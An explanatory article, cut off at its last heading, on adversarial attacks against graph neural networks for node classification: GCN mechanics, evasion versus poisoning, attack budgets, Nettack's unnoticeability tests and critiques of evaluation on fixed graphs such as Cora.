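# Adversarial attacks on node classification in a single fixed graph

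## Classifying the nodes of one fixed graph

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links, called edges, between some pairs of them. Node classification is the task of predicting a class for every node. In the standard example, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. Each paper has a record of the words it contains, but only a few have a known topic, and the task is to predict the topics of the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists other problems of the same form, such as detecting fraud in a network of transactions or predicting what a protein does from the proteins it interacts with.

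An adversarial attack on node classification is a deliberate, usually small change to the graph data that makes some of the predictions wrong. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented the first study of these attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. They were concerned because node classifiers were likely to be used on the web, where spammers already add false information to social networks and fraudsters already manipulate reviews.

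### The graph as two matrices

The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column for each of the $N$ nodes, with $A_{uv} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and $A_{uv} = 0$ otherwise. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. Most researchers ignore the direction of citations, so $A$ is symmetric. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. In a citation network, $X_{vi} = 1$ usually means that paper $v$ contains word $i$. The graph is the pair $G = (A, X)$.

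Every node also has a true class, but the learner receives it only for a subset $V_L$ of labelled nodes and has to predict it for the rest. The labelled subset can be very small. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic. That is 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora, a citation network with seven topics, and 60 of the 19,717 papers in PubMed, which has three.

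With so few labels, a classifier that uses only the words in each paper is not very accurate. Edges help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a paper's neighbours are evidence about its class. Kipf and Welling measured the value of this evidence by training a comparable network with the edges removed. On Cora, accuracy was 55.1% without the edges and 81.5% with them. On Citeseer, another citation network, the figures were 46.5% and 70.3%, and on PubMed 71.4% and 79.0%. This reliance on edges makes a classifier vulnerable, since anyone who can edit them can tamper with the evidence it uses.

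Some graphs lack homophily. In a heterophilous graph, linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Kipf and Welling cautioned that edges need not encode similarity.

### The graph convolutional network

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that computes each node's prediction from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes. The standard GNN in the attack literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN) that Kipf and Welling introduced, usually with two layers:

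$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(1)}\right) W^{(2)}\right)$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. First, every node gets an edge to itself, which gives $\tilde{A} = A + I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A paper's own words then count alongside its neighbours' words. Second, each entry shrinks according to how many edges the nodes at its two ends have:

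$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \, \tilde{d}_v}}$$

Here $\tilde{d}_u$ is the degree of node $u$, meaning its number of edges, with the edge to itself included. (In matrix form this is $\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $\tilde{D}$ has the degrees on its diagonal.)

The rest of the formula is computed from the inside out. The product $\hat{A}X$ replaces each paper's word record with a weighted sum of its own record and those of its neighbours. The weight matrix $W^{(1)}$, learned in training, condenses each sum into a short list of hidden values; Kipf and Welling used 16 on the citation networks. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second $\hat{A}$ takes the same weighted sum of the hidden values, and a second learned matrix $W^{(2)}$ turns the result into one score per class. Softmax rescales each node's scores into probabilities that add up to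 one. The entry $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for node $v$, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training chooses the two weight matrices so as to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{v \in V_L} \ln Z_{v,c_v}$$

where $c_v$ is the known class of node $v$. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the right class on every labelled node. On Cora, with its 1,433 word features, 140 such terms have to settle about 23,000 weights.

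Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$ carries information across one edge, and the formula contains two of them, so a prediction depends on the features of nodes up to two edges away and no further. A small case makes this concrete. Take four papers in a chain, $t$–$k$–$w$–$x$, and leave out ReLU, so that the two mixing steps collapse into the single matrix $\hat{A}^2$. The weights in the row of $\hat{A}^2$ that belongs to paper $t$ are then:

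| Paper whose features enter | Distance from $t$ | Weight in the scores of $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 0.42 |
| $k$ | 1 | 0.34 |
| $w$ | 2 | 0.14 |
| $x$ | 3 | 0 |

Restoring the ReLU changes the size of these influences but cannot create one where the weight is zero, so the words of paper $x$ have no effect on the prediction for $t$. The edge between $x$ and $w$ does have a slight effect, because it counts towards the degree of $w$. Deleting it raises the weight of $w$ from 0.14 to 0.17.

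Each additional layer lets a GNN use information from nodes one edge further away. In practice this distance stays short, because Kipf and Welling got their best results on the citation networks with two or three layers.

The two-edge limit holds only for a model whose weights stay fixed. All nodes share the same $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, which are learned from all the labelled nodes, so a change to the data before training can affect the prediction for a node at any distance from the change.

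### Transductive and inductive learning

In transductive learning, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges, but not their labels. In inductive learning, the model must classify nodes that were absent during training.

Node classification on Cora is transductive. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings*, whose data splits Kipf and Welling reused, Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016) describe transductive methods as training on the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the test data without its labels. A GCN on Cora therefore trains on the whole of $A$, including every citation to or from a test paper, and the whole of $X$, including the words of every test paper. It also uses the classes of the nodes in $V_L$, but not those of the test papers. Researchers usually also set aside a validation set, whose labels they use to choose settings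 and decide when to stop training, but not to compute the training loss.

The test papers therefore affect training even though their topics are hidden. When the model predicts the topic of a labelled paper, it averages in the words of that paper's neighbours, some of which are test papers, so the words in those test papers influence the weights.

*Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) tested inductive classification on a larger citation network of 302,424 papers in six biology-related fields. The model was trained on papers from 2000 to 2004 and tested on those from 2005. Training used neither the 2005 papers nor any citations from them. In a second experiment, on protein interaction networks, the model was trained on 20 graphs and tested on two different ones.

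*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes transductive from inductive learning by which errors count. A transductive learner has to minimise its errors on a known set of unlabelled nodes, whereas an inductive learner has to minimise its expected errors on new nodes that may join the graph through edges not known in advance.

The distinction comes more from the set-up than from the model. Neither $W^{(1)}$ nor $W^{(2)}$ depends on the number of nodes, so a trained GCN can process a paper that is added later. The survey *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) makes the same point but cautions that the learned weights may depend heavily on the training graph.

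Evidence that seeing the test nodes during training helps is mixed. Yang and colleagues built a transductive and an inductive version of one method. The transductive version was much more accurate on Cora (75.7% against 61.2%), but the inductive version was slightly ahead on Citeseer and PubMed. The inductive version also had to predict from a paper's words alone, without its citations, so the gap on Cora probably reflects the missing citations at least as much as the lack of early access to the test nodes.

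Attack research has mostly used the transductive setting, partly because the familiar datasets were designed for it. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses it to compare attacks and defences. Zügner and colleagues pointed out when this research began that the test nodes in this setting are part of the training data, so an attacker who alters a test node before training also alters the training data.

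### Reaching one node through another

Consider an ordinary image classifier after training. Its verdict on a photograph depends on that photograph and on the model's fixed weights. An attacker who wants a different verdict has to change the photograph itself, because changing some other picture in the collection achieves nothing. (Tampering with the training pictures beforehand is another matter, and can affect the verdict on a picture that the attacker never touched.)

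Linked data removes this restriction. In the chain of four papers, an attacker who rewrites the words of $w$ changes the scores of $t$ without altering the model, $t$ itself or any of $t$'s citations. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, the node that the attacker wants misclassified, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. They call an attack direct if the attacker manipulates only the target, and an influencer attack if the attacker manipulates only other nodes. Their example is a fraudster who hijacks several accounts in a social network to change the classification of an account outside his control.

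The attacker can get around the two-edge limit by adding an edge between $t$ and a distant paper $z$. This makes $z$ a neighbour of $t$ and brings the neighbours of $z$ within two edges. Under homophily, a paper from a different class is likely to be a good choice of $z$, because its words will dilute the evidence for the right topic. The effect of a single false edge depends on how many neighbours $t$ already has. If $t$ had two, the new paper is one neighbour in three; if it had ninety-nine, the new paper is one in a hundred. Ngo and colleagues accordingly treat high-degree nodes as harder to attack, and they criticise earlier evaluations for testing too few of them.

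Still, it was not certain in advance that attacks would work. Zügner and colleagues noted that pooling evidence from many linked nodes might make a prediction more robust than relying on a single node, but that altering one node might also cause errors in the predictions for all the nodes around it.

### The benchmark graphs

Most experiments on these attacks use a handful of small graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation networks, and Polblogs is a network of political blogs. Cora is the best known. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) repeats a common description of it as "the MNIST of graph-based learning", a reference to the dataset of handwritten digits that has long been a starting point for work on image classifiers.

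The same dataset name can refer to different data. The first three rows below give the versions that Kipf and Welling used. The last three give the versions in the 2018 paper by Zügner and colleagues, who kept only the largest connected component of each graph, the largest set of nodes in which a path of edges connects every pair.

| Graph | Version | Nodes | Edges | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
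| Cora | whole graph | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 |
| Citeseer | whole graph | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | whole graph | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 |
| Cora-ML | largest component | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| Citeseer | largest component | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| Polblogs | largest component | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

Restricting Citeseer to its largest component discards more than a third of its papers. Cora-ML cannot be a trimmed version of the Cora in the first row, since its largest component alone has more nodes than that whole graph. Attack results on "Cora" or "Citeseer" are therefore hard to compare without knowing which version each paper used. The average degrees also matter, because five added edges more than double the neighbourhood of a typical Citeseer paper but only slightly enlarge that of a typical political blog.

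The division into training and test nodes also varies. Zügner and colleagues labelled 20% of the nodes, half for training and half for validation, and Ngo and colleagues use the same proportions. On PubMed this gives nearly 2,000 training labels, compared with the 60 that Kipf and Welling used. Which nodes are selected also affects accuracy. When Kipf and Welling replaced the standard split of Citeseer with random splits of the same size, average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 67.9% without any attack. A reported attack that lowers accuracy by two points should be compared with this variation.

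Ngo and colleagues still use Cora, Citeseer and PubMed for homophilous graphs. They add two heterophilous graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, and one large graph from the OGB collection. The large graph fills a gap, because most early attacks dealt only with graphs of fewer than 5,000 nodes, and many attacks and defences still do not scale much beyond that.

### What an attacker can alter

An attacker can alter the graph's edges, node features or set of nodes, normally within a budget that caps the number of changes. Adding an edge changes two entries of $A$ from 0 to 1, since the matrix is symmetric, and deleting an edge changes them back to 0. In a social network, this means creating a fake friendship or removing a real one. Altering a feature changes an entry of $X$, as when someone inserts a word into a paper. Adding a node, for example by opening a new account, gives both matrices a new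 row and $A$ a new column, which the attacker can fill in without controlling any existing account.

The remaining possibility is to corrupt the labels of nodes in $V_L$. The labels appear only in the loss $L$, so a false label has no effect unless the model trains on it. Changing $A$ or $X$, however, can alter the output of an already trained GCN, because both matrices appear in the expression for $Z$.

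## Attacking before or after training

An evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the model learns from altered data.

### One objective, two sets of weights

Write $G' = (A', X')$ for the altered graph and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ for the set of altered graphs that the attacker's budget allows. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, which for a GCN are $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$, and let $t$ be a target node whose true class is $c_t$. In the formulation of Zügner and colleagues, the attacker looks for

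$$\max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \left( \max_{c \neq c_t} \ln Z'_{tc} - \ln Z'_{t c_t} \right), \qquad Z' = f_{\theta^*}(A', X')$$

The expression in brackets is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the true class. Reversing its sign gives the classification margin, and the model misclassifies $t$ when this margin is negative. An attacker who wants to harm many nodes at once can replace the expression with the number of misclassified nodes.

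The formula leaves open where the weights $\theta^*$ come from, and this is the only difference between the two kinds of attack:

$$\text{evasion:}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A, X) \qquad\qquad \text{poisoning:}\quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A', X')$$

In evasion, $\theta^*$ is constant because training ends before the attacker changes the graph. In poisoning, the altered graph affects the weights during training and is also the model's input when it predicts the class of $t$. Poisoning a collection of training photographs affects predictions only through the weights, since the photograph being classified may be unaltered.

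### The cost of retraining

To test a candidate change in an evasion attack, the attacker runs the trained model once on the altered graph $G'$. Poisoning is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution of another. The attacker chooses $G'$ in the outer problem, and the model is trained on $G'$ in the inner problem. Because the trained model depends on $G'$, evaluating each candidate exactly requires a complete training run.

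Cora has 2,708 nodes, so an attacker could add or delete an edge between any of 3,665,278 pairs of nodes. If training took one second, trying each change on its own would take six weeks. Trying every combination of two changes would take about 200,000 years.

For continuous data, earlier researchers had solved such problems by replacing the inner problem with the equations that hold at its solution and then following a gradient. Zügner and colleagues ruled this out for graphs because edges are either present or absent and a neural network has too many parameters. To avoid solving the inner problem, they trained a simplified GCN on the clean graph as a surrogate for the real model and picked changes that fooled it while its weights stayed fixed. They then trained the real model on the altered graph, so the changes were chosen as an evasion attack but tested as a poisoning attack. Later attacks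 differentiate through the training steps, using derivatives called meta-gradients.

### The case for retraining

Zügner and colleagues accepted this extra difficulty because they thought evasion suits transductive learning poorly. A transductive model trains on the same graph it has to classify, so it is normally retrained if the graph changes. An evasion attack assumes that the old weights stay in use, an assumption they called "not realistic" in this setting. The two categories come from research on independent examples, where test data and training data are separate.

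The strength of this argument depends on how the model is used. It holds for an analyst who labels some nodes, trains a model, reads the predictions and trains a new model next time. It is weaker for a company that retrains its fraud model once a month and applies it every day, because the company can spend weeks applying a model trained before a false edge was added. But that company's graph also gains genuine accounts and transactions between training runs, so its task is no longer purely transductive.

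The same paper directly compares the two timings. For each target in the Cora citation data, the attacker could make two more changes than the target had edges, or about eight for a typical paper in the dataset. The researchers measured the GCN's margin on the target with the weights learned from the clean graph and again after retraining, averaging over ten runs. Attacks on the target's own edges and words worked at both timings, and even the retrained model misclassified almost every target. Influencer attacks, which change only other nodes, were weaker but also worked at both timings.

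Changes chosen against fixed weights can therefore still work after the model is retrained. This is probably because eight changes transform the neighbourhood of one paper but barely move weights learned from thousands of edges. To corrupt the weights themselves, an attack would need many more changes or a different choice of edges.

### A model that stores the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues found a separate problem with evasion on a fixed graph, and they came to it from the defender's side. They were studying adversarial training, in which the learner attacks its own model at every training step and fits the weights to the altered graph that results. The purpose is to reduce errors under evasion attacks. Number the labelled nodes $1$ to $m$ and the unlabelled nodes $m+1$ to $n$, and let $f(G)_i$ be the class that model $f$ predicts for node $i$. Two error counts then matter:

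$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f) = \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G)_i \neq y_i\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \max_{G' \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \; \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G')_i \neq y_i\right]$$

A model is perfectly robust if it makes the same number of errors on the clean graph as on the worst graph that the attacker can supply.

Now take any GNN $f$ and attach a memory that holds the training graph. Call the result $\tilde f$. Given an altered graph $G'$, the new model discards it, fetches the stored $G$ and returns $f(G)$. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

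$$\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f) = \mathcal{L}_{0/1}(\tilde f) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde f)$$

The first equality holds because replacing the clean graph with itself changes nothing. The second holds because $\tilde f$ gives the same output for every $G'$, so every attack produces the same number of errors. This construction turns a GCN that is 81.5% accurate on Cora into a model that keeps that accuracy under every evasion attack, whatever the budget.

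Proposition 1 holds for any $f$, even an inaccurate one. It assumes only that the clean graph was available during training, that it already contained every test node, and that nobody except the attacker has changed it since. Under those conditions, the owner could replace the model with a list of its 2,708 predicted topics, saved at training time, and the list would be just as robust.

Adversarial training looks for the weights that minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$. This is hard because each choice of weights has its own worst graph. By Proposition 2, the stored copy solves this problem, given two premises.

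The first premise is that the attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so that $G \in \mathcal{B}(G)$. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as the clean loss, so $\mathcal{L}_{0/1}(f_\theta) \leq \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for all weights $\theta$. If the attacker had to change something, the change might remove a misleading edge, and the inequality could fail. All the usual definitions satisfy this premise, since they treat the budget as a maximum and permit zero changes.

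The second premise is that ordinary training has found weights $\theta^*$ with the smallest possible clean error. Call that number of errors $e^*$. By Proposition 1, the model with the stored copy also makes exactly $e^*$ errors under attack. By the inequality above, a model without the copy makes at least $e^*$ errors in its worst case, whatever its weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = e^* \leq \min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f_\theta)$$ However cleverly someone trains the same GNN to resist attacks, it cannot make fewer worst-case errors than the ordinary model with a stored copy.

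The premise about $\theta^*$ is strong. The clean error counts mistakes on the unlabelled nodes, whose classes the learner does not have, so the learner cannot minimise it directly. Proposition 2 therefore describes an ideal learner. Proposition 1 does not have this limitation, since the model it describes is easy to build.

### How self-training leaks the clean graph

Gosch and colleagues found that existing defences had been benefiting from a milder version of the stored-copy trick. They listed eight earlier papers on adversarial training for GNNs. All eight used the transductive setting, and seven considered only evasion.

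The leak came through self-training, a common way to use unlabelled nodes. The learner first trains a model on the labelled nodes. It then treats that model's predictions for all the other nodes as true labels (pseudo-labels) and trains a second model from scratch on the full set. In the transductive setting, the first model makes these predictions from the clean graph, and the pseudo-labelled nodes include the test nodes. The second model has therefore already trained on a clean-graph predicted label for every test node before the attacker changes the graph.

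The researchers trained a GCN on Cora normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both, then compared the four models' accuracy under attack. During adversarial training, the adversary could change 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to it helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could leave the model less robust than normal training did. The results were similar for other GNN architectures, on Citeseer, and when the training adversary could change only 5% of the edges. Most of the robustness that Kaidi Xu and colleagues credited to adversarial training in 2019 therefore came from the pseudo-labels used in self-training.

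Even so, the GCN remained far from perfectly robust. Its mixing step is fixed, so false neighbours always enter the sum. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with GPRGNN, a GNN that can learn how much to rely on edges. It first computes class scores $H$ from each node's own features, and then combines them as

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left( \sum_{k=0}^{10} \gamma_k \, \hat{A}^k H \right)$$

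where the coefficients $\gamma_k$ are learned. The term with $k = 0$ uses no edges at all. If training drives the other coefficients to zero, the model ignores the graph.

They trained GPRGNN with pseudo-labels against an adversary that could make as many changes as the graph had edges. The next table gives test accuracy under two attacks. PGD (projected gradient descent) adjusts many candidate edges at once by following the gradient of the attacker's loss. FGSM, named after the fast gradient sign method for images, flips one edge at a time.

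| Graph | Attack | No changes | 5% of edges | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | PGD | 82.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Cora | FGSM | 82.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| Cora-ML | PGD | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Cora-ML | FGSM | 81.8% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| Citeseer | PGD | 71.8% | 71.8% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Citeseer | FGSM | 71.8% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

No other attack tested did more damage than FGSM at the full budget. The accuracy of a GCN with the same adversarial training fell rapidly.

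Their explanation is that GPRGNN had learned to behave like a network without edges and had memorised which pseudo-label went with which set of words. The accuracy itself supports this. When Kipf and Welling trained a network on Cora without edges, it reached only 55.1%. A model that gets 82% while barely using the edges must have received the edge information some other way, and the pseudo-labels are the obvious route. GPRGNN had in effect built the stored list of answers through ordinary training, with each paper's words as the key for looking up its topic. (These attacks changed only edges. An attacker who rewrote the words would be tampering with the key.)

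### Where the argument stops

None of this applies to poisoning, because the attacker changes the graph before the learner receives it. The learner has only $G'$ and never sees the clean $G$, so even memorizing the training data perfectly would preserve the attacker's changes. Pseudo-labels do not reveal the clean graph either, because the first model computes them from $G'$. An owner with dated backups might notice the changes, but the backups are information from outside the learning problem.

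The argument also fails for graphs that change for legitimate reasons. In the inductive setting, the model is judged on new nodes, such as a paper published next year, which a stored copy of the graph doesn't contain. If existing nodes can gain and lose genuine edges, freezing the graph also discards those changes along with the adversarial ones. Gosch and colleagues conclude that robustness to evasion matters most for data that also change naturally, because only then does a model have to use some changes and resist others.

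The paper's inductive experiments show how much the setting matters. The researchers removed the test nodes from the training graph and added them back only for evaluation. The figures below are accuracies on Cora-ML under PR-BCD, a gradient attack that works on one random block of node pairs at a time. The number of edges it could change was limited to 25% of the number the attacked nodes had.

| Training | GCN | GPRGNN |
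|---|---|---|
| Normal | 38.0% | 46.6% |
| Self-training | 44.3% | 54.9% |
| Self-training and adversarial training | 44.7% | 69.0% |

GPRGNN with both kinds of training was 82.5% accurate on the clean graph, so the attack lowered its accuracy by more than 13 points. In the transductive test, the same attack at 25% had reduced it by only a tenth of a point. The two results are not exactly comparable, because the transductive model trained against a stronger adversary, but accuracy clearly no longer stays nearly constant under attack. Adversarial training does help GPRGNN here, adding about 14 points to its accuracy with self-training alone. It adds almost nothing for the GCN even here, so the poor record of adversarial training had two causes, the leak and an architecture that could not adapt. The averages cover only three random splits, and the standard errors are as large as several points.

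Remembering the clean training graph still gives a defender some protection when the graph grows. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the defender can easily reverse a change between two nodes that were both in that graph. This is practical in a citation network, where a paper's reference list is final once the paper is published, so a new link between two old papers is suspicious. It is less practical in a social network, where a new link between two old accounts may mean that their owners have become friends.

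Together, the two objections mean that evasion rarely applies to a strictly fixed graph. If the owner retrains after the change, the attack is poisoning. If the owner does not retrain and the graph had no reason to change, the saved predictions are still valid. Evasion experiments on Cora can still measure how sensitive a trained GCN is to false edges, because an ordinary GCN stores no copy of the graph. They are much weaker evidence that a defence works, since a defence can score well by memorising the clean graph.

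### Two recent responses

Gosch and colleagues urged researchers to move work on evasion to the inductive setting. Akhondzadeh and colleagues, who use a genetic algorithm to search for damaging edge changes, work in that setting. They train on a clean subgraph and add the validation and test nodes later. They report transductive comparisons only in an appendix, "for completeness".

Ngo and colleagues keep the transductive setting and score every attack at both timings. For each target, the attack produces one altered graph. They run the model trained on the clean graph on this altered graph and record its prediction, then train a new model on the altered graph and record that model's prediction. Because both scores come from the same changes, the comparison isolates the effect of retraining. It also takes a lot of computation, because five data splits, three runs per split and 50 targets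 per run require 750 retrainings for each combination of attack, dataset, budget and model.

The memorisation argument applies to their evasion scores for defended models but not to their poisoning scores. The poisoning test is slightly easier on the model's owner than a real attack, because the researchers choose settings such as the number of layers on clean data and keep them for the retrained model. A real victim would have to both tune and retrain the model on the poisoned graph.

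With one changed edge per target on Cora, all seven attacks fooled a GCN slightly more often after retraining than before. Retraining alone may explain some of that increase. The targets are nodes that the first model classified correctly, ten of them by the narrowest margins, and a model retrained from a different random start could misclassify some of them even on the clean graph.

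## How much the attacker may change, and what counts as unnoticeable

An attacker who could rewrite the whole graph could produce almost any prediction, so researchers set a budget $\Delta$. Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \leq \Delta$$

The first sum counts altered features and the second counts altered edges. The condition $u<v$ makes each edge count once. Every change counts equally, whether the attacker adds an edge, deletes one or inserts a word. This is a simplification because some changes are harder to make than others. On a social network, for example, sending a friend request is much easier than making two other people end a friendship.

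### Budgets for the graph and for the node

A local budget caps the changes at each node, while a global budget caps the total over the whole graph, usually as a share of its edges.

Attacks on a single target normally use a local budget. Zügner and colleagues set the budget for their attack, Nettack, at the target's degree plus two, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. For a typical paper in Cora-ML, this allows about eight changes. That is a negligible 0.1% of the graph's 7,981 edges, but enough to delete all of the paper's citations and add two false ones.

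Attacks on many nodes normally use a global budget, which limits the total number of changes but not where they go. Gosch and colleagues, in their paper on adversarial training, objected that such budgets are far too large. They calculated that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, when the average degree is 5.68. That figure counts every undirected edge twice, and 5% of 7,981 edges is 399. The objection still holds, because 399 changes is 70 times the average degree and enough to completely rewire about 50 typical papers in the graph.

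Their experiments suggest that attacks use the budget this way. They ran PR-BCD, the block-by-block gradient attack, on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%. Most of the nodes misclassified because of the attack had received more changes than they originally had edges.

They then built a version of the attack, LR-BCD, that stays within both kinds of limit. For most datasets, they capped the number of edges each node could gain or lose at half its original number, rounded down. A paper with one citation can't be changed, and a paper with two or three can have one change. The table gives the accuracy of a normally trained GCN in their inductive evasion tests, with a global budget of 25%.

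| Graph | No changes | Global limit only | Global and local limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 38.0% | 48.5% |
| Cora | 79.9% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 39.3% | 52.8% |

The local limit reduces the accuracy lost to the attack by 4 to 14 points, depending on the graph. The attack still lowers the GCN's accuracy by at least 24 points on every graph, so most of the damage does not depend on rewiring whole neighbourhoods.

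The choice of budget also affects defences. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network of karate club members against an attacker with only a global limit, the model learned to ignore the edges almost entirely. When they added local limits, it became robust and still used the edges.

### Nettack's two tests

Zügner and colleagues thought that a budget alone was not enough to keep changes unnoticeable, especially when a difficult target requires a large one. A researcher can limit the change to each pixel of an image and then look at the result, but an edge can only be added or removed, and nobody can judge a graph of thousands of nodes by eye. Zügner and colleagues therefore accepted only changes that preserve two statistical properties of the clean graph.

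One property is the distribution of degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls roughly in proportion to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Most nodes have few edges and a handful have very many. The researchers estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

where the sum covers the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least some minimum $d_{\min}$. They do this for the clean graph, for the altered graph, and for both lists of degrees pooled together.

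A likelihood-ratio test then compares two explanations of the degrees. Either both lists come from one power law with the pooled exponent, or each list has its own. The test statistic $\Lambda$ is twice the log-likelihood gained by allowing separate exponents. A value near zero means that separate exponents explain the data hardly any better, so the two graphs look alike in this respect. (The log-likelihood formula printed in the paper adds a term that a power law subtracts, so it should not be copied as it stands.)

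Nettack may make a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. If both lists were large independent samples from the same power law, $\Lambda$ would exceed this threshold 95% of the time, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.95. The conventional p-value of 0.05 would put the threshold at 3.84, nearly a thousand times higher.

The p-value is unusual because the conventional one limits false alarms to one in twenty, but someone looking for tampering worries more about missing it. The researchers could not easily compute the probability of a miss. Since it generally falls as the tolerance for false alarms rises, they set that tolerance very high.

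The test is less strict than the 95% figure suggests, because that figure applies to independent samples, whereas the altered graph shares nearly all its degrees with the clean one. Adding eight edges to one Cora-ML paper changes nine degrees out of 2,810. With 2,000 nodes in the test, $\Lambda$ reaches 0.004 only when the estimate of $\alpha - 1$ moves by about 0.2%, and an attacker can offset added edges by deleting others.

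The other property is which features occur together. Deleting a word always passes this test, because it creates no new combination of words. For additions, the researchers build a second graph whose nodes are words, with an edge between two words if some paper in the clean data contains both. Let $S_u$ be the set of words in paper $u$. A random walker starts at one of these words, chosen with equal probability, and takes one step along a random edge. The probability of arriving at a new word $i$ is

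$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|} \sum_{j \in S_u} \frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have occurred together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words that have occurred with $j$. The probability is highest when $i$ has occurred with every word in the paper. Nettack may add $i$ only if its probability is more than half of that maximum.

Suppose a paper has three words, which have occurred with 4, 10 and 100 other words. The maximum score is $(0.25 + 0.1 + 0.01)/3 = 0.12$, so the threshold is half that, 0.06. Words that have occurred with fewer others add more to the score, so a new word that has occurred only with the first scores 0.083 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the other two scores 0.037 and fails.

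Neither test hindered Nettack much on Cora-ML, and it still succeeded with both in force. Without them, $\Lambda$ grew as the changes accumulated. The test on words made the words Nettack added more plausible. Without that test, it added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models, and neither word had appeared in its new class before. With the test, the most frequent additions to neural-network papers included "probability" and "bayesian", which had appeared there 38 and 28 times. Some accepted words were still rare in their class, such as "reported", which had appeared in only one paper on probabilistic models.

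### Whether anyone would notice

Zügner and colleagues did not try their altered graphs on human inspectors or on a detector, so the claim that the changes are unnoticeable rests on the tests alone. The degree distribution describes the whole graph, but someone checking for fraud may look at a single account or paper. A reader could become suspicious of eight irrelevant entries in one bibliography without knowing the degree distribution across 2,810 papers.

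Nor does either test compare the two ends of an edge. A false citation between papers with no words in common can pass, provided that the degrees stay in balance. A detector that measured the similarity of linked papers might flag it immediately. (An attacker who expected this could choose papers from another field that happen to use similar words.)

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) make a more basic criticism in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*. They show that an attacker can destroy the information in a graph without changing any node's degree. If one edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, both of class 0, and another joins $u$ and $v$, both of class 1, the attacker can replace them with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. All four nodes keep their degrees, so $\Lambda$ is exactly zero, but two edges within classes have become two edges between classes. Repeating the swap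 turns a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without failing the degree test. Each swap uses four changes from the budget, which is the only limit on the damage.

The same paper extends the argument to degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree, which Jintang Li and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a measure of noticeability. The swap also preserves assortativity if $i$ has the same degree as $u$, and $j$ the same degree as $v$. Li and colleagues' measurements suggest that the measure is too insensitive, since highly effective attacks changed it by less than 1% on most datasets. A homophily test that other researchers designed for added nodes barely reacts to changed edges. Gosch and colleagues also point out that many real graphs do not follow a power law.

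### When false edges change the right answer

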